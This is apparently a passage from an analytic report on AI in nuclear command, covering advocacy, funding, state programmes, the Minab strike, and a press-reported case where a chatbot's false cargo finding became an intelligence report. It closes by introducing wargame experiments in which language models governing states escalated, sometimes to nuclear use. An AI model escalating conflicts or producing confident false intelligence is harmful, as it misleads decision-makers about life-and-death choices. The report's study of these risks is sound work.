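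Statements by the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists show roughly when the subject reached people outside specialist circles. In *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), the board's main worry about military AI was weapons that kill without human supervision, and it repeated that worry in *A new abnormal* (2019). By January 2020 it had extended its concern to nuclear weapons, writing in the *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* that armed forces were already using AI in command and control, and that nuclear command must "remain firmly in the hands of human decision makers".

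Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American "dead hand" is a likelier prompt for the board's statement than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nearly three years later. The proposal had appeared five months before the statement, and Field had examined it in the Bulletin. Herbert Lin, who was serving on the board in 2019, also knew the older debate, having written about missile defence software for SIPRI's 1987 book.

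After ChatGPT's release, the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave AI much more space. In *A moment of historic danger* (2024), it called generative AI the year's most significant development in disruptive technology. It gave the example of someone connecting ChatGPT to "the metaphorical nuclear launch button", but said the threat to humanity would then come from the weapons rather than the AI. In *Closer than ever* (2025), it asked how far states would let machines make military decisions, including those on nuclear use. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), it urged the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command. The Bulletin also cited the head of US Strategic Command, who had said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might become part of the decision-support systems.

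The Doomsday Clock is a poor measure of the danger from AI in particular, because the board that sets it uses its judgement to weigh nuclear arsenals, climate change, biological threats and technology together. When the board moved the hands 20 seconds closer to midnight in 2020, its main reason was that leaders were dismantling the agreements and institutions that had kept these dangers in check.

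Films had prepared the public long before. *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) has a Soviet doomsday machine that nobody can switch off. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer nearly starts a war because it is playing a game. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet deliberately starts a war. Specialists refer to these films too. O'Brien called his reply to Lowther and McGiffin *Whither Skynet?*, and Field's article was titled *Strangelove redux*.

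These films help explain why the idea needed so little introduction, but they are too old to explain why interest grew when it did. They may also have drawn attention to the wrong danger, that of a machine launching missiles by itself. Most specialists worry more about a president who approves a launch after reading misleading information on a screen.

### Who paid

For most of this period, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation in Chicago was the largest private donor in the nuclear field. It gave $460 million over three decades and then another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* records that the foundation decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that it "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time it had allowed.

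MacArthur spent a further $30 million as it left the nuclear field. *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field* lists among the recipients the Bulletin, the Stimson Center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to prevent nuclear attacks and accidents. The grants supported institutions that worked on nuclear policy generally, so they helped several of the groups that later spoke about AI keep operating. In *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees told Inside Philanthropy that nuclear security suffered more than any other field MacArthur was leaving, because it had so few other donors.

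That left the Carnegie Corporation of New York as the largest private funder. (The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a separate think tank that receives some of the Corporation's money.) In *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), the Corporation says its nuclear grants since 1983 total about $180 million, or roughly $4 million a year. MacArthur spent about $17 million a year before deciding to leave. The Corporation's recent spending is probably above its long-run average, but it could hardly replace MacArthur's funding alone.

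In 2025 it therefore formed a consortium with Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The partners planned to give $10.2 million over two years, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York made technology one of its themes. In the foundation's announcement, a programme officer said it was "well-positioned to lead new thinking" on advanced technology and nuclear danger. It had already helped pay for the studies by SIPRI and by Horowitz and colleagues that established the field before 2021. It later funded *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), also at SIPRI.

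The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which responds to a Carnegie call for solutions. The project is to produce a list of specific options for making AI safer in nuclear operations. Kimball also used the word "firebreaks" for the human checkpoints he proposed in 2026.

Carnegie's grants of January 2026 suggest that its money only partly explains the subject's prominence. The announcement mentioned AI in its opening paragraph, but only two of the twenty grant descriptions do. One grant, worth $400,000, or about 5 per cent of the total, pays for training nuclear specialists in AI and is the only one explicitly about AI's effect on nuclear policy. The other gives the peacebuilding group Search for Common Ground $450,000 to use AI to simulate how conflicts escalate. Other recipients may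 also study the subject, but most of the money went to older concerns such as crisis communication, verification and the effects of nuclear war.

Governments also funded work on the subject. The German Federal Foreign Office funded Chernavskikh's 2024 background paper for SIPRI, which distinguished the kinds of software people call AI. It also supported *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) and a two-day SIPRI workshop on priorities for the subject. Since 2023 it has financed a German research cluster on new military technology, in which PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, works with two universities.

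Germany has no nuclear weapons and relies on American ones for protection, so it has an interest in how the US command system works but little say over it. In German-funded work, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan called on states to go beyond the phrase "human in the loop" and set clear limits on how much AI, and what kind, they would allow in nuclear systems. Germany's nuclear-armed allies had not made commitments this precise.

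SIPRI also held a separate workshop in Stockholm, which it says drew diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Few official forums could bring together so many of those states to discuss AI.

### Newcomers from the AI side

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, works on extreme risks from technology, especially AI. When the Doomsday Clock moved in 2017, FLI listed AI and nuclear weapons as separate dangers among several growing threats to humanity's existence (Future of Life Institute, 2017). In 2026 it was funding work on the connection between them.

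In February 2026 it funded a meeting in Washington of more than 60 people from government, industry, research and philanthropy. The Federation of American Scientists, which former Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, hosted the meeting. The speakers included Senator Markey, who had introduced the 2023 bill against autonomous launch. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion.

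Participants thought that using AI in research and development might carry less risk, while using it to advise decision-makers could carry extreme risk. The Federation offered a list of policy options for discussion rather than as a joint position. These options would favour uses such as maintenance and support for verification, and guard against "function creep", in which a state adopts a program for a harmless task and gradually comes to use it for a more sensitive one.

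Unlike Lowther and McGiffin, one panellist thought delay can calm a crisis, because diplomats and officials who have to talk to one another act more slowly and with more restraint. This argument is strongest for the hours and days before anyone launches a missile. It is weaker when a president's satellites have just reported an attack, unless the president is willing to wait.

Participants at the meeting also noted that policymakers often know too little about AI models to write precise rules for them, and that developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their models would behave there. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit in the San Francisco area, works on this problem by connecting technologists with policymakers. It runs a project on AI in nuclear command, and its director of nuclear policy, Sylvia Mishra, co-wrote two of the studies that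 describe how such systems work.

Carnegie's $400,000 grant to IST was for a two-year training programme, because most nuclear experts outside government "lack the technical fluency" to judge what AI will do to deterrence (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* (2025)). More than 100 people applied for the first course, and the 26 admitted included members of the US armed forces, civilian agencies and national laboratories, according to IST's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). They spent a week in the Bay Area. Afterwards, Murphy argued in *Two Black Boxes* that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently needed to understand each other's work.

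Training of this kind gets little publicity, but it may influence policy more than a famous person's signature on a declaration, because the participants work in the institutions that will buy and test the software. By then, an AI-risk organisation was paying nuclear specialists to think about AI, and a nuclear funder was paying a technology institute to teach it.

### From Chicago to Castel Gandolfo

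Two meetings of Nobel laureates, exactly a year apart, show how much more prominent AI had become in nuclear campaigning. The first ended in Chicago on 16 July 2025, the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test. A group of laureates organised it with the Bulletin, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and Pugwash, an international association of scientists that has worked for disarmament since the 1950s.

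The second assembly met from 14 to 16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, and ended with a press conference at Rome's city hall. Pugwash was again an organising partner. The Vatican hosted the meeting two months after Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical calling for a global effort to regulate AI. The table draws on the declaration of the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War (2025), the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (the Rome Declaration, 2026), and an account of the Rome meeting in Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026).

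| | Chicago, 2025 | Castel Gandolfo and Rome, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated subject | Prevention of nuclear war | AI and nuclear war |
| Participants | About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts | 30 laureates and about 20 AI researchers among some 200 people |
| Place of AI in the text | One of nine paragraphs of requests | Five of six principles |
| AI in nuclear command | "Meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" | A treaty against "reckless integration"; no automated system to make the final launch decision |
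| Decision to use nuclear weapons | At least two people | No rule on numbers |
| AI in general | More dialogue between states | A coordinated slowdown; liability for developers; no fully automated self-improvement that people cannot monitor and halt |

Not everyone at the Chicago meeting seems to have signed the resulting appeal. UChicago News (2025) reports that 13 laureates and 40 experts supported it.

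The Rome text is more ambitious in form, because it calls for a treaty where the Chicago text asked states to act on their own, but it may require less of them. The word "reckless" would leave governments free to integrate AI carefully, and no government considers its own programme reckless. The ban on automated launch decisions, like the Biden–Xi statement, covers only the last step, whereas the Chicago text asked for human control over all of nuclear command.

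The Rome participants also dropped the Chicago signatories' idea of a two-person rule. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike, so the rule would have changed who holds that power. It would have guarded against a leader who is mistaken, drunk or deceived, whether or not a computer was involved. The Chicago signatories had justified the rule by citing "the fallibility of human beings", a point that campaigns tend to leave out when they concentrate on keeping humans in charge.

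The Rome Declaration's last principle, on nuclear disarmament, contains the measures that would probably reduce the danger most. The participants asked states to lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions, move away from launch on warning, and negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period. Elsewhere they called on nuclear states to conduct "fail-safe reviews" of how someone could use AI to manipulate or take control of nuclear forces. This is one of the more practical requests, because a state could conduct such a review alone and in secret.

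Much of the rest has little to do with nuclear weapons. The participants warned of mass job losses, supported a UN scientific panel on AI and asked developers to publish the principles that guide their models. The link between AI and nuclear weapons is partly an analogy. Pugwash's secretary general, Karen Hallberg, compared the present with the dawn of the nuclear age in her opening speech, as Pugwash records in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. Participants at the Washington meeting five months earlier had found the comparison useful but incomplete. Governments built and controlled the bomb, whereas private companies lead AI development, and the effects of a nuclear explosion are far better understood than the risks of AI.

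Some of the same people took part in both assemblies. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who chairs the Clock's board, helped organise the Chicago meeting and spoke at the press conference in Rome. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, signed the Chicago declaration. A year later he explained the appeal of the Vatican by saying that he might reach a million people, but the Pope could reach two billion. Pugwash said the meeting had two purposes, to study the risks and to raise public awareness. Religion Watch interprets the Vatican's part as a bid to become a moral convenor on AI and to make protecting people from machine power a theme of Leo's papacy.

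Response to the declaration has been cautious. In *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, Clarke (2026) reports that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called it "a useful starting point" that would matter only if governments turned it into rules. On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published a separate appeal, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Clarke summarises their concern as losing control of AI systems in general. Support for slowing AI was evidently growing inside the industry, but the appeal does not show that the industry had adopted the nuclear half of the Rome programme.

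### AI companies as participants

Clarke reports that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended the Castel Gandolfo meeting. Their companies were already involved through a different part of the subject, the risk that a model might help someone build a nuclear weapon or attack a nuclear site.

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded a series of discussions between AI developers and nuclear security experts. Lackner and Kara, who reported the results, divide an attack on a nuclear facility into choosing the target, planning the attack and carrying it out. The experts thought a model would help most with the first two tasks. Licence applications, environmental studies and court records contain a great deal about nuclear sites, but few attackers could work through so much technical material. A model might combine it, guess what the redacted passages contained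 and identify the weakest site. Some of the experts doubted that the newest models added much, because older software can also search large amounts of data.

Companies can contribute less on weapon design, because the relevant knowledge is secret and a developer may not know which answers are dangerous, though the US government does. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had developed a filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, to separate worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

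All of this work concerns criminals and terrorists. It does not address what nuclear-armed governments might do with AI, which is the main subject of the security debate. Those governments are also potential customers of AI companies. Participants in the Washington meeting thought that AI companies should voluntarily rule out the use of their models in nuclear launch authority. A company would give up little by adopting such a rule, since no government has publicly asked for a model that can launch missiles. A rule that also covered warning or targeting would be more demanding.

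In February 2026, the Pentagon set Anthropic a deadline in a dispute over the safeguards on the company's models. The Federation of American Scientists cites the case as a lesson in what happens when industry and government are "not aligned". The federation does not connect the dispute to any nuclear use, so the case is better evidence about military contracts in general than about AI in nuclear command.

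### Which explanation fits the dates?

Writers on the subject give several reasons for its rise, most of which do not fit the order of events, though they seem plausible on their own.

| Explanation | Dates that fit | Dates that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover from autonomous weapons | The Clock's board worried about these weapons in 2018 and 2019, then about nuclear command in 2020 | Diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without much public interest in the nuclear side |
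| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The bill in Congress, April 2023; the space given to generative AI in the Clock statement of 2024 | RAND's workshops, 2017; the Clock's warning, 2020; the promise by France, the UK and the US, July 2022 |
| Modernisation of nuclear command | Strategic Command's interest in AI for decision support | A programme that runs for decades has no turning point to match |
| Collapse of arms control | The end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 2019; the expiry of New START, 2026 | None, but it explains alarm about nuclear weapons and not about AI |
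| Funders' priorities | Carnegie's support for the early studies; its consortium of 2025 | MacArthur's withdrawal, just as governments were becoming interested |

ChatGPT made the danger easier to explain to the public. It cannot have created the subject, because the research literature, the Doomsday Clock warning and the first joint promise by nuclear powers all came before it. Until 2023, anyone explaining the danger had to start by explaining machine learning. Millions of people then used a fluent program that sometimes invented facts, and they could easily imagine what it might do in a command post. This helped campaigners, but it also encouraged people to think of chatbots, when the software in a warning system might be quite different.

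Funding explains who worked on the subject better than it explains when leaders took it up. Attention grew after MacArthur withdrew its funding, when it should have fallen if money had driven the rise. Scarce funding may still have influenced what institutes studied, since an institute that has lost its main donor has good reason to choose topics the remaining donors like, and technology was one of them. How far such incentives also distort claims about the danger is a separate question.

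Nuclear modernisation drew attention to the subject mostly inside the United States. The Federation of American Scientists cites an official projection that American nuclear forces will cost nearly $1 trillion over ten years, and new command systems are a major part of the programme. Officials replacing old computers have to decide whether the new ones should include AI, which made the question practical for them. Modernisation is unlikely to have influenced Mexico's diplomats or the Vatican.

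Enthusiasm for AI also coincided with hostility between nuclear powers in the 1980s, and the literature on AI and nuclear weapons faded when both did. All three returned in the 2010s. Two episodes are not enough to prove a rule, but they suggest that neither better AI nor worse international relations would have been enough alone to produce it. ChatGPT may help explain why the later debate reached the Pope, while the debate of the 1980s stayed among specialists.

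Yearly counts of articles would test these explanations more precisely than a handful of dates. The articles would need careful sorting, because a search for "AI" and "nuclear" would also return stories about reactors for data centres. The counts would also have to separate specialist journals from newspapers, because the explanation that fits the first specialists probably does not fit the public, which took up the subject later.

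## What is known about AI in nuclear forces today?

Public interest has grown much faster than public knowledge of the systems. American officials have said that the command responsible for US nuclear forces already uses AI in its work. But in the statements that analysts quote, officials do not identify any program that detects an attack or advises a president, and specialists disagree about how far integration has gone.

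When assessing any claim, it is useful to ask whether the AI works inside the launch chain, the steps from the first sensor reading to the launch of a missile. Blair's timeline allows about half an hour for these steps, which leaves little time to catch a mistake. Software that schedules repairs or helps design a warhead can also go wrong, but people usually have months to notice.

### What Strategic Command has said

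Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), a SIPRI survey of official documents, technical journals and industry reports, found that the United States publishes far more than China or India. Saalman quotes two statements by General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command before Admiral Richard Correll. Kimball quotes a third, by Correll, and Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) covers a fourth.

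| Date | Occasion | What AI does, or would do | Inside the launch chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Cotton's speech in Omaha | Inform commanders faster; help combine conventional and nuclear forces | Possibly, but with no system named |
| March 2025 | Cotton's testimony | "Enable and accelerate human decision-making" | Yes, as a plan |
| March 2026 | Correll's testimony | Analyse and interpret "vast data streams" | Unclear, since he did not specify the data |
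| August 2026 | Correll's speech in Tampa | Extend the effects of a war far beyond the battlefield | No, he was describing modern conflict in general |

Correll's testimony is the strongest of these statements, but it leaves unclear how AI is used in nuclear forces. He told a House subcommittee on 17 March 2026 that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". He presented this as a response to the Pentagon's campaign for an "AI-first" workforce, which suggests he meant tools for staff rather than for missile warning. Strategic Command also has non-nuclear tasks, and a data stream could be anything from satellite images to maintenance logs.

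Cotton's testimony a year earlier helps to interpret Correll's statement. Cotton said there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which implies that the gap was still open. He also said he needed data scientists and computing platforms that could work at several levels of classification. Strategic Command could have closed the gap within twelve months, but it seems more likely that Correll meant software that runs alongside the nuclear systems. An analyst can start using a new program within weeks, whereas nuclear command systems have been slow to adopt new computing.

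Software outside the launch chain can still affect decisions made within it. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI in and around nuclear command may give leaders false confidence in their information. He wanted nuclear-armed states to examine their conventional platforms and sensors as well as their command systems. A president who joins a warning conference already has a view of the enemy's intentions, and that view may rest on analysis done with AI weeks earlier.

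Cotton's hope of combining conventional and nuclear capabilities raises a similar problem. Kimball fears that misconfigured software meant mainly for conventional operations could lead to the accidental use of a nuclear weapon. Several other safeguards would also have to fail, including the codes that launch crews check. It is easier to imagine shared software passing bad information from a conventional battle to the people watching for a nuclear attack.

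### Budgets, equipment and laboratories

Published budget totals are too broad to show how American nuclear forces use AI, although a budget should reveal more than a speech because the government has to tell contractors what to build. The ten-year projection of nearly $1 trillion for these forces covers submarines and bombers as well as software. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the armed services also operate systems for Strategic Command, and the money for these is elsewhere in the defence budget. Finding AI in NC3 would require descriptions of individual programmes, and the most sensitive of those are secret.

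At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2025), a speaker praised Cotton for drawing up a "roadmap" for NC3 technology, but this does not show that the roadmap includes AI. Dumbacher judges that most upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital, and nothing in this record contradicts that.

The Air Force manages its terminals, radios and support devices for nuclear command as a single "weapon system", which Saalman lists among the places where AI may help to diagnose faults. She says only that AI "may have been" or is being integrated in such areas. This equipment is part of the launch chain, but software that predicts when a radio will fail does not interpret an attack or choose a response. Its worst error would probably be to miss a fault in a radio, which might leave a bomber crew without its orders.

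Bombers are harder to classify because some, such as the B-52, can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Saalman lists maintenance, planning and pods of AI-driven sensors among the possible uses of AI for the B-52. American policy requires "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force, so the same software on the same aircraft could fall under different rules depending on the mission.

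The best-documented uses of AI are those furthest from the launch chain. In March 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration published a strategy for using AI to design warheads faster, simulate materials, compare inspection data with computer models and monitor the stockpile. The national laboratories also use OpenAI's models. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced four pilot projects with advanced models, for 15 uses ranging from command and control to software development. These projects are closer in function to the launch chain, but Saalman does not connect them with nuclear forces.

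### China

The Chinese government publishes principles for its nuclear forces but few operational details. In a November 2025 white paper, it listed strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities it was building. When it discussed military AI, it called for human control over "relevant weapons systems" but did not specifically mention nuclear weapons.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from outside China. Saalman cites a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American organisation, which concludes that orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight from the top military leadership to the launch units. The study also describes new radars and warning satellites that would send data to joint command posts. Saalman infers that AI would help to sift those data. This is a reasonable inference about what China would find useful,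 but it does not show that China has installed such a system.

Drawing on technical, media and industry reports, she also links AI to guidance in the DF-26 missile, and to decision-making and situational awareness in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. Guidance operates after launch, so it affects where a missile lands, not whether anyone fires it. The early-warning claim matters much more because it would put AI at the first step of the launch chain. But "AI" in an industry report can mean anything from a neural network to an ordinary signal filter, and manufacturers have a reason to apply the term broadly.

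In February 2018 the South China Morning Post quoted a scientist who described a project to give Chinese nuclear submarines an AI system with "its own thoughts". The system would reduce the commander's workload, perhaps by using neural networks to interpret sonar. CNAS (2018) found it notable that someone on so sensitive a project was talking to an English-language newspaper, and suspected that Beijing wanted the story to attract attention. If so, the report is better evidence of the impression China wanted to give foreigners than of its submarines' capabilities.

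Chinese academic writing is not an independent check either. Saalman notes that Chinese experts draw on Western writing and study American systems closely, so a worry about AI in a Chinese journal may have come from American writing. The journals are still useful evidence of what Chinese specialists fear. In 2018, for example, researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that American technology for tracking mobile launchers was worrying both China and Russia. They suggested attacking or deceiving the enemy's sensors, much as participants in RAND's workshops had a year earlier.

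### The other seven states

**Russia.** *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a memorandum from the American research organisation CNA, lists Russia, the United States and China as states that see great promise in AI and are modernising their nuclear forces, but this does not establish that Russia uses AI in those forces. Russia has revealed Poseidon, an underwater drone that crosses oceans and must do much of its own navigation because radio signals hardly reach it. Rule-based software could do this, though, and the navigation begins only after launch. Perimeter would be inside the launch chain, but published accounts of it do not describe machine learning.

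Britain and France promised in 2022 to maintain human control, but they did not identify the software this covers. The promise is therefore evidence of their policy, but not of what their warning or planning systems contain.

**India.** Saalman found signs that AI is used in manufacturing nuclear-capable missiles such as the Agni and in the management systems of new warships, including nuclear vessels. Neither use is part of a launch decision. A July 2022 government report on military AI covered command systems, surveillance and autonomous weapons but did not use the word "nuclear". Indian envoys also refused to discuss the subject with Saalman. This consistent official silence looks deliberate, but it doesn't indicate whether India has a secret programme.

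**Pakistan.** Its very short warning time gives Pakistan a reason to want automation, but that is not evidence that it has any.

**Israel.** The Israeli government does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to describe the software that controls them. Boulanin and colleagues left Israel out of their survey of national AI plans. Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza is evidence only about its conventional forces.

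North Korea declared in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically". The declaration is unusual because it is an official statement about the launch chain itself, but it is unclear from it whether any software is involved.

### How strong is the evidence?

The findings look different when sorted by the kind of source behind them.

| Kind of source | Main findings | What remains uncertain |
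|---|---|---|
| Official statement | AI helps to design and maintain US warheads; Strategic Command uses it to analyse data | Which data, and whether any concern an attack |
| Procurement, technical or industry record | Possible fault diagnosis in US command equipment; AI in Indian missile production and Chinese radars | What the software does, and whether it is in service |
| Expert inference | AI in Chinese warning networks; AI in a future US naval data link | Whether the system exists |
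| Press report | An AI assistant for Chinese submarine commanders | Whether anyone built it |
| Speculation | China losing control of its arsenal to an AI | Everything |

The last row comes from the Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, which quotes a magazine editor's warning about "a rabid artificial intelligence system". The editor describes a scenario, but the passage gives no evidence that China has connected such a system to its weapons.

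Official statements are the best evidence of whether a state uses AI in its nuclear forces at all, because a commander who misleads Congress takes a risk. They are less useful for details, and a contract that specified a program's inputs, outputs and users would be more informative than any four-star officer's testimony. Press reports vary most in quality. A story that several insiders confirm can be better evidence of a particular event than an expert's inference, though it may be weak evidence of how common such events are.

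Across the rows, the evidence is strongest for tasks outside the launch chain and weakest for warning and advice to leaders. States may have adopted AI first where mistakes do least harm, or they may be keeping the sensitive uses secret. Both are probably true to some extent, but it is impossible to tell from the public record how much each contributes.

### Gaza and Minab

Recent wars offer better evidence of how armed forces use AI under pressure, though only for conventional weapons. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying members of Hamas. A human was formally in the loop, since a person approved each target. But early in the Gaza war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

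On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. According to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), officials said in a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, and they blamed outdated intelligence. American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day with the help of Maven, a command system made by Palantir. One team reviewing those targets one at a time over 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each. This is only a rough indication of the pace, because many people were working in parallel and planners had presumably prepared some targets earlier.

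How much AI contributed to the Minab strike is still uncertain. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cited press reports that an analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Planners working without AI could have made the same mistake using the same database. Maven probably sped up the process, which let the military act on more of its old data before anyone rechecked it. Palantir has since changed the system so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

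This is more relevant to nuclear targeting than to nuclear warning. A target list can become outdated whether the weapons assigned to it are nuclear or conventional. Planners have years to review prepared nuclear plans, but not a new option drawn up in a crisis. Warning systems depend on live readings from satellites and radars, so an outdated record of a building would not mislead them. Both examples come from investigations of failures, and nobody has published a count of the mistakes that such systems prevented, so the examples cannot show whether AI made targeting worse overall.

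AI also helped the weaker side in the wider conflict around the Iran war. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who was using its Claude models to track American naval forces from public information, including ships' transponder signals. Missile submarines on patrol don't broadcast these signals, so this kind of tracking is far from threatening second-strike capability.

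### The false report about a Chinese ship

The case closest to the nuclear question came to light on 18 September 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) of CNN cited four people familiar with the episode, who said that the American military had nearly intercepted a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had said that the ship was in the Middle East with components for a nuclear weapons programme.

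Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's manifest. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Readers apparently took it for ordinary analysis because it had the usual format.

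The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's error and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Several important details are missing. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. People familiar with the military's AI systems suspected that the chatbot was a commercial model under another name, but nobody has identified it publicly. Retellings also differ on who found the error. Schuler credits officials, whereas The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations analyst. The Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报) reports in *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……*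 (2026) that the cargo was going to Iran, but according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. The material they released does not independently establish the failures, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), so the account is a well-sourced press report, not an official finding. The claim that the incident nearly started a war is one person's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest, and the report does not establish how close the boarding came to happening.

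If the account is accurate, it shows how a guess can gain credibility as it passes through an organisation. The first use of AI produced an error, and the second removed the signs that would have made a reader suspicious. Something similar happened in June 1980, when a faulty chip made NORAD's test messages look like real warnings.

People were in the loop throughout. The analyst chose to trust the chatbot, other people read the report, and commanders planned the operation. None of this would have broken a government's promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The safeguard that worked was having someone with enough time go back and examine the original evidence, which a president with seven minutes could not do.

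The episode does not show that a chatbot has any part in nuclear warning. The ship was supposedly carrying nuclear cargo, but the report concerned smuggling, not an attack. A claim about cargo may depend on one person's reading of a few documents, while American missile warning relies on satellites and radars that measure different things. A language model's mistake about a manifest is almost no evidence of how often a program would mistake sunlight for a rocket plume.

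The political situation is the more plausible connection, because leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm. A false intelligence report, or a clash at sea caused by one, could make them expect an attack without affecting any nuclear system.

The case also does not establish that AI makes such errors more common. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Social media users quoted by the Global Times were less willing to blame AI, and recalled the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion and the mistaken American bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan. To settle the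 question, an investigator would need to know how many reports analysts now write with AI and how often these are wrong compared with the rest.

### Why insiders may not know either

Even the Pentagon may not have that figure. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification. American officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. There is no single standard for checking what the tools produce. An analyst can therefore use AI in work that bears on nuclear decisions even if no one has approved an AI project for nuclear forces.

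Classification also divides knowledge among insiders. An engineer may know one of the many American NC3 systems thoroughly but have no permission to learn about another. Former officials can describe how the whole process worked when they served, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly when software changes every few months. Serving commanders see more but have reasons to be vague. General phrases such as Correll's "vast data streams" let them show their superiors that they are adopting AI without showing an enemy where to attack it.

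Congressional oversight is also limited. Warner and Reed are the senior Democrats on the Senate Intelligence and Armed Services committees, respectively, yet they and Coons cited public reports when they described the failures. They may have known more than they could put in a public letter, but they also asked investigators whether other serious failures in AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed. They wanted the inspectors general to have unrestricted access and the public to see more of the findings.

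## What do experiments with language models and with people show?

Outsiders cannot test the real systems, so researchers have tested substitutes. In some experiments, language models play the leaders of rival states in a wargame, and researchers record how far they escalate. In others, people read about a nuclear crisis and say how they would respond. The debate has few numbers, and many of them come from these experiments, including the 95 per cent of simulated crises in which AI is said to have chosen nuclear weapons.

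### Eight countries run by chatbots

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each run, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it.

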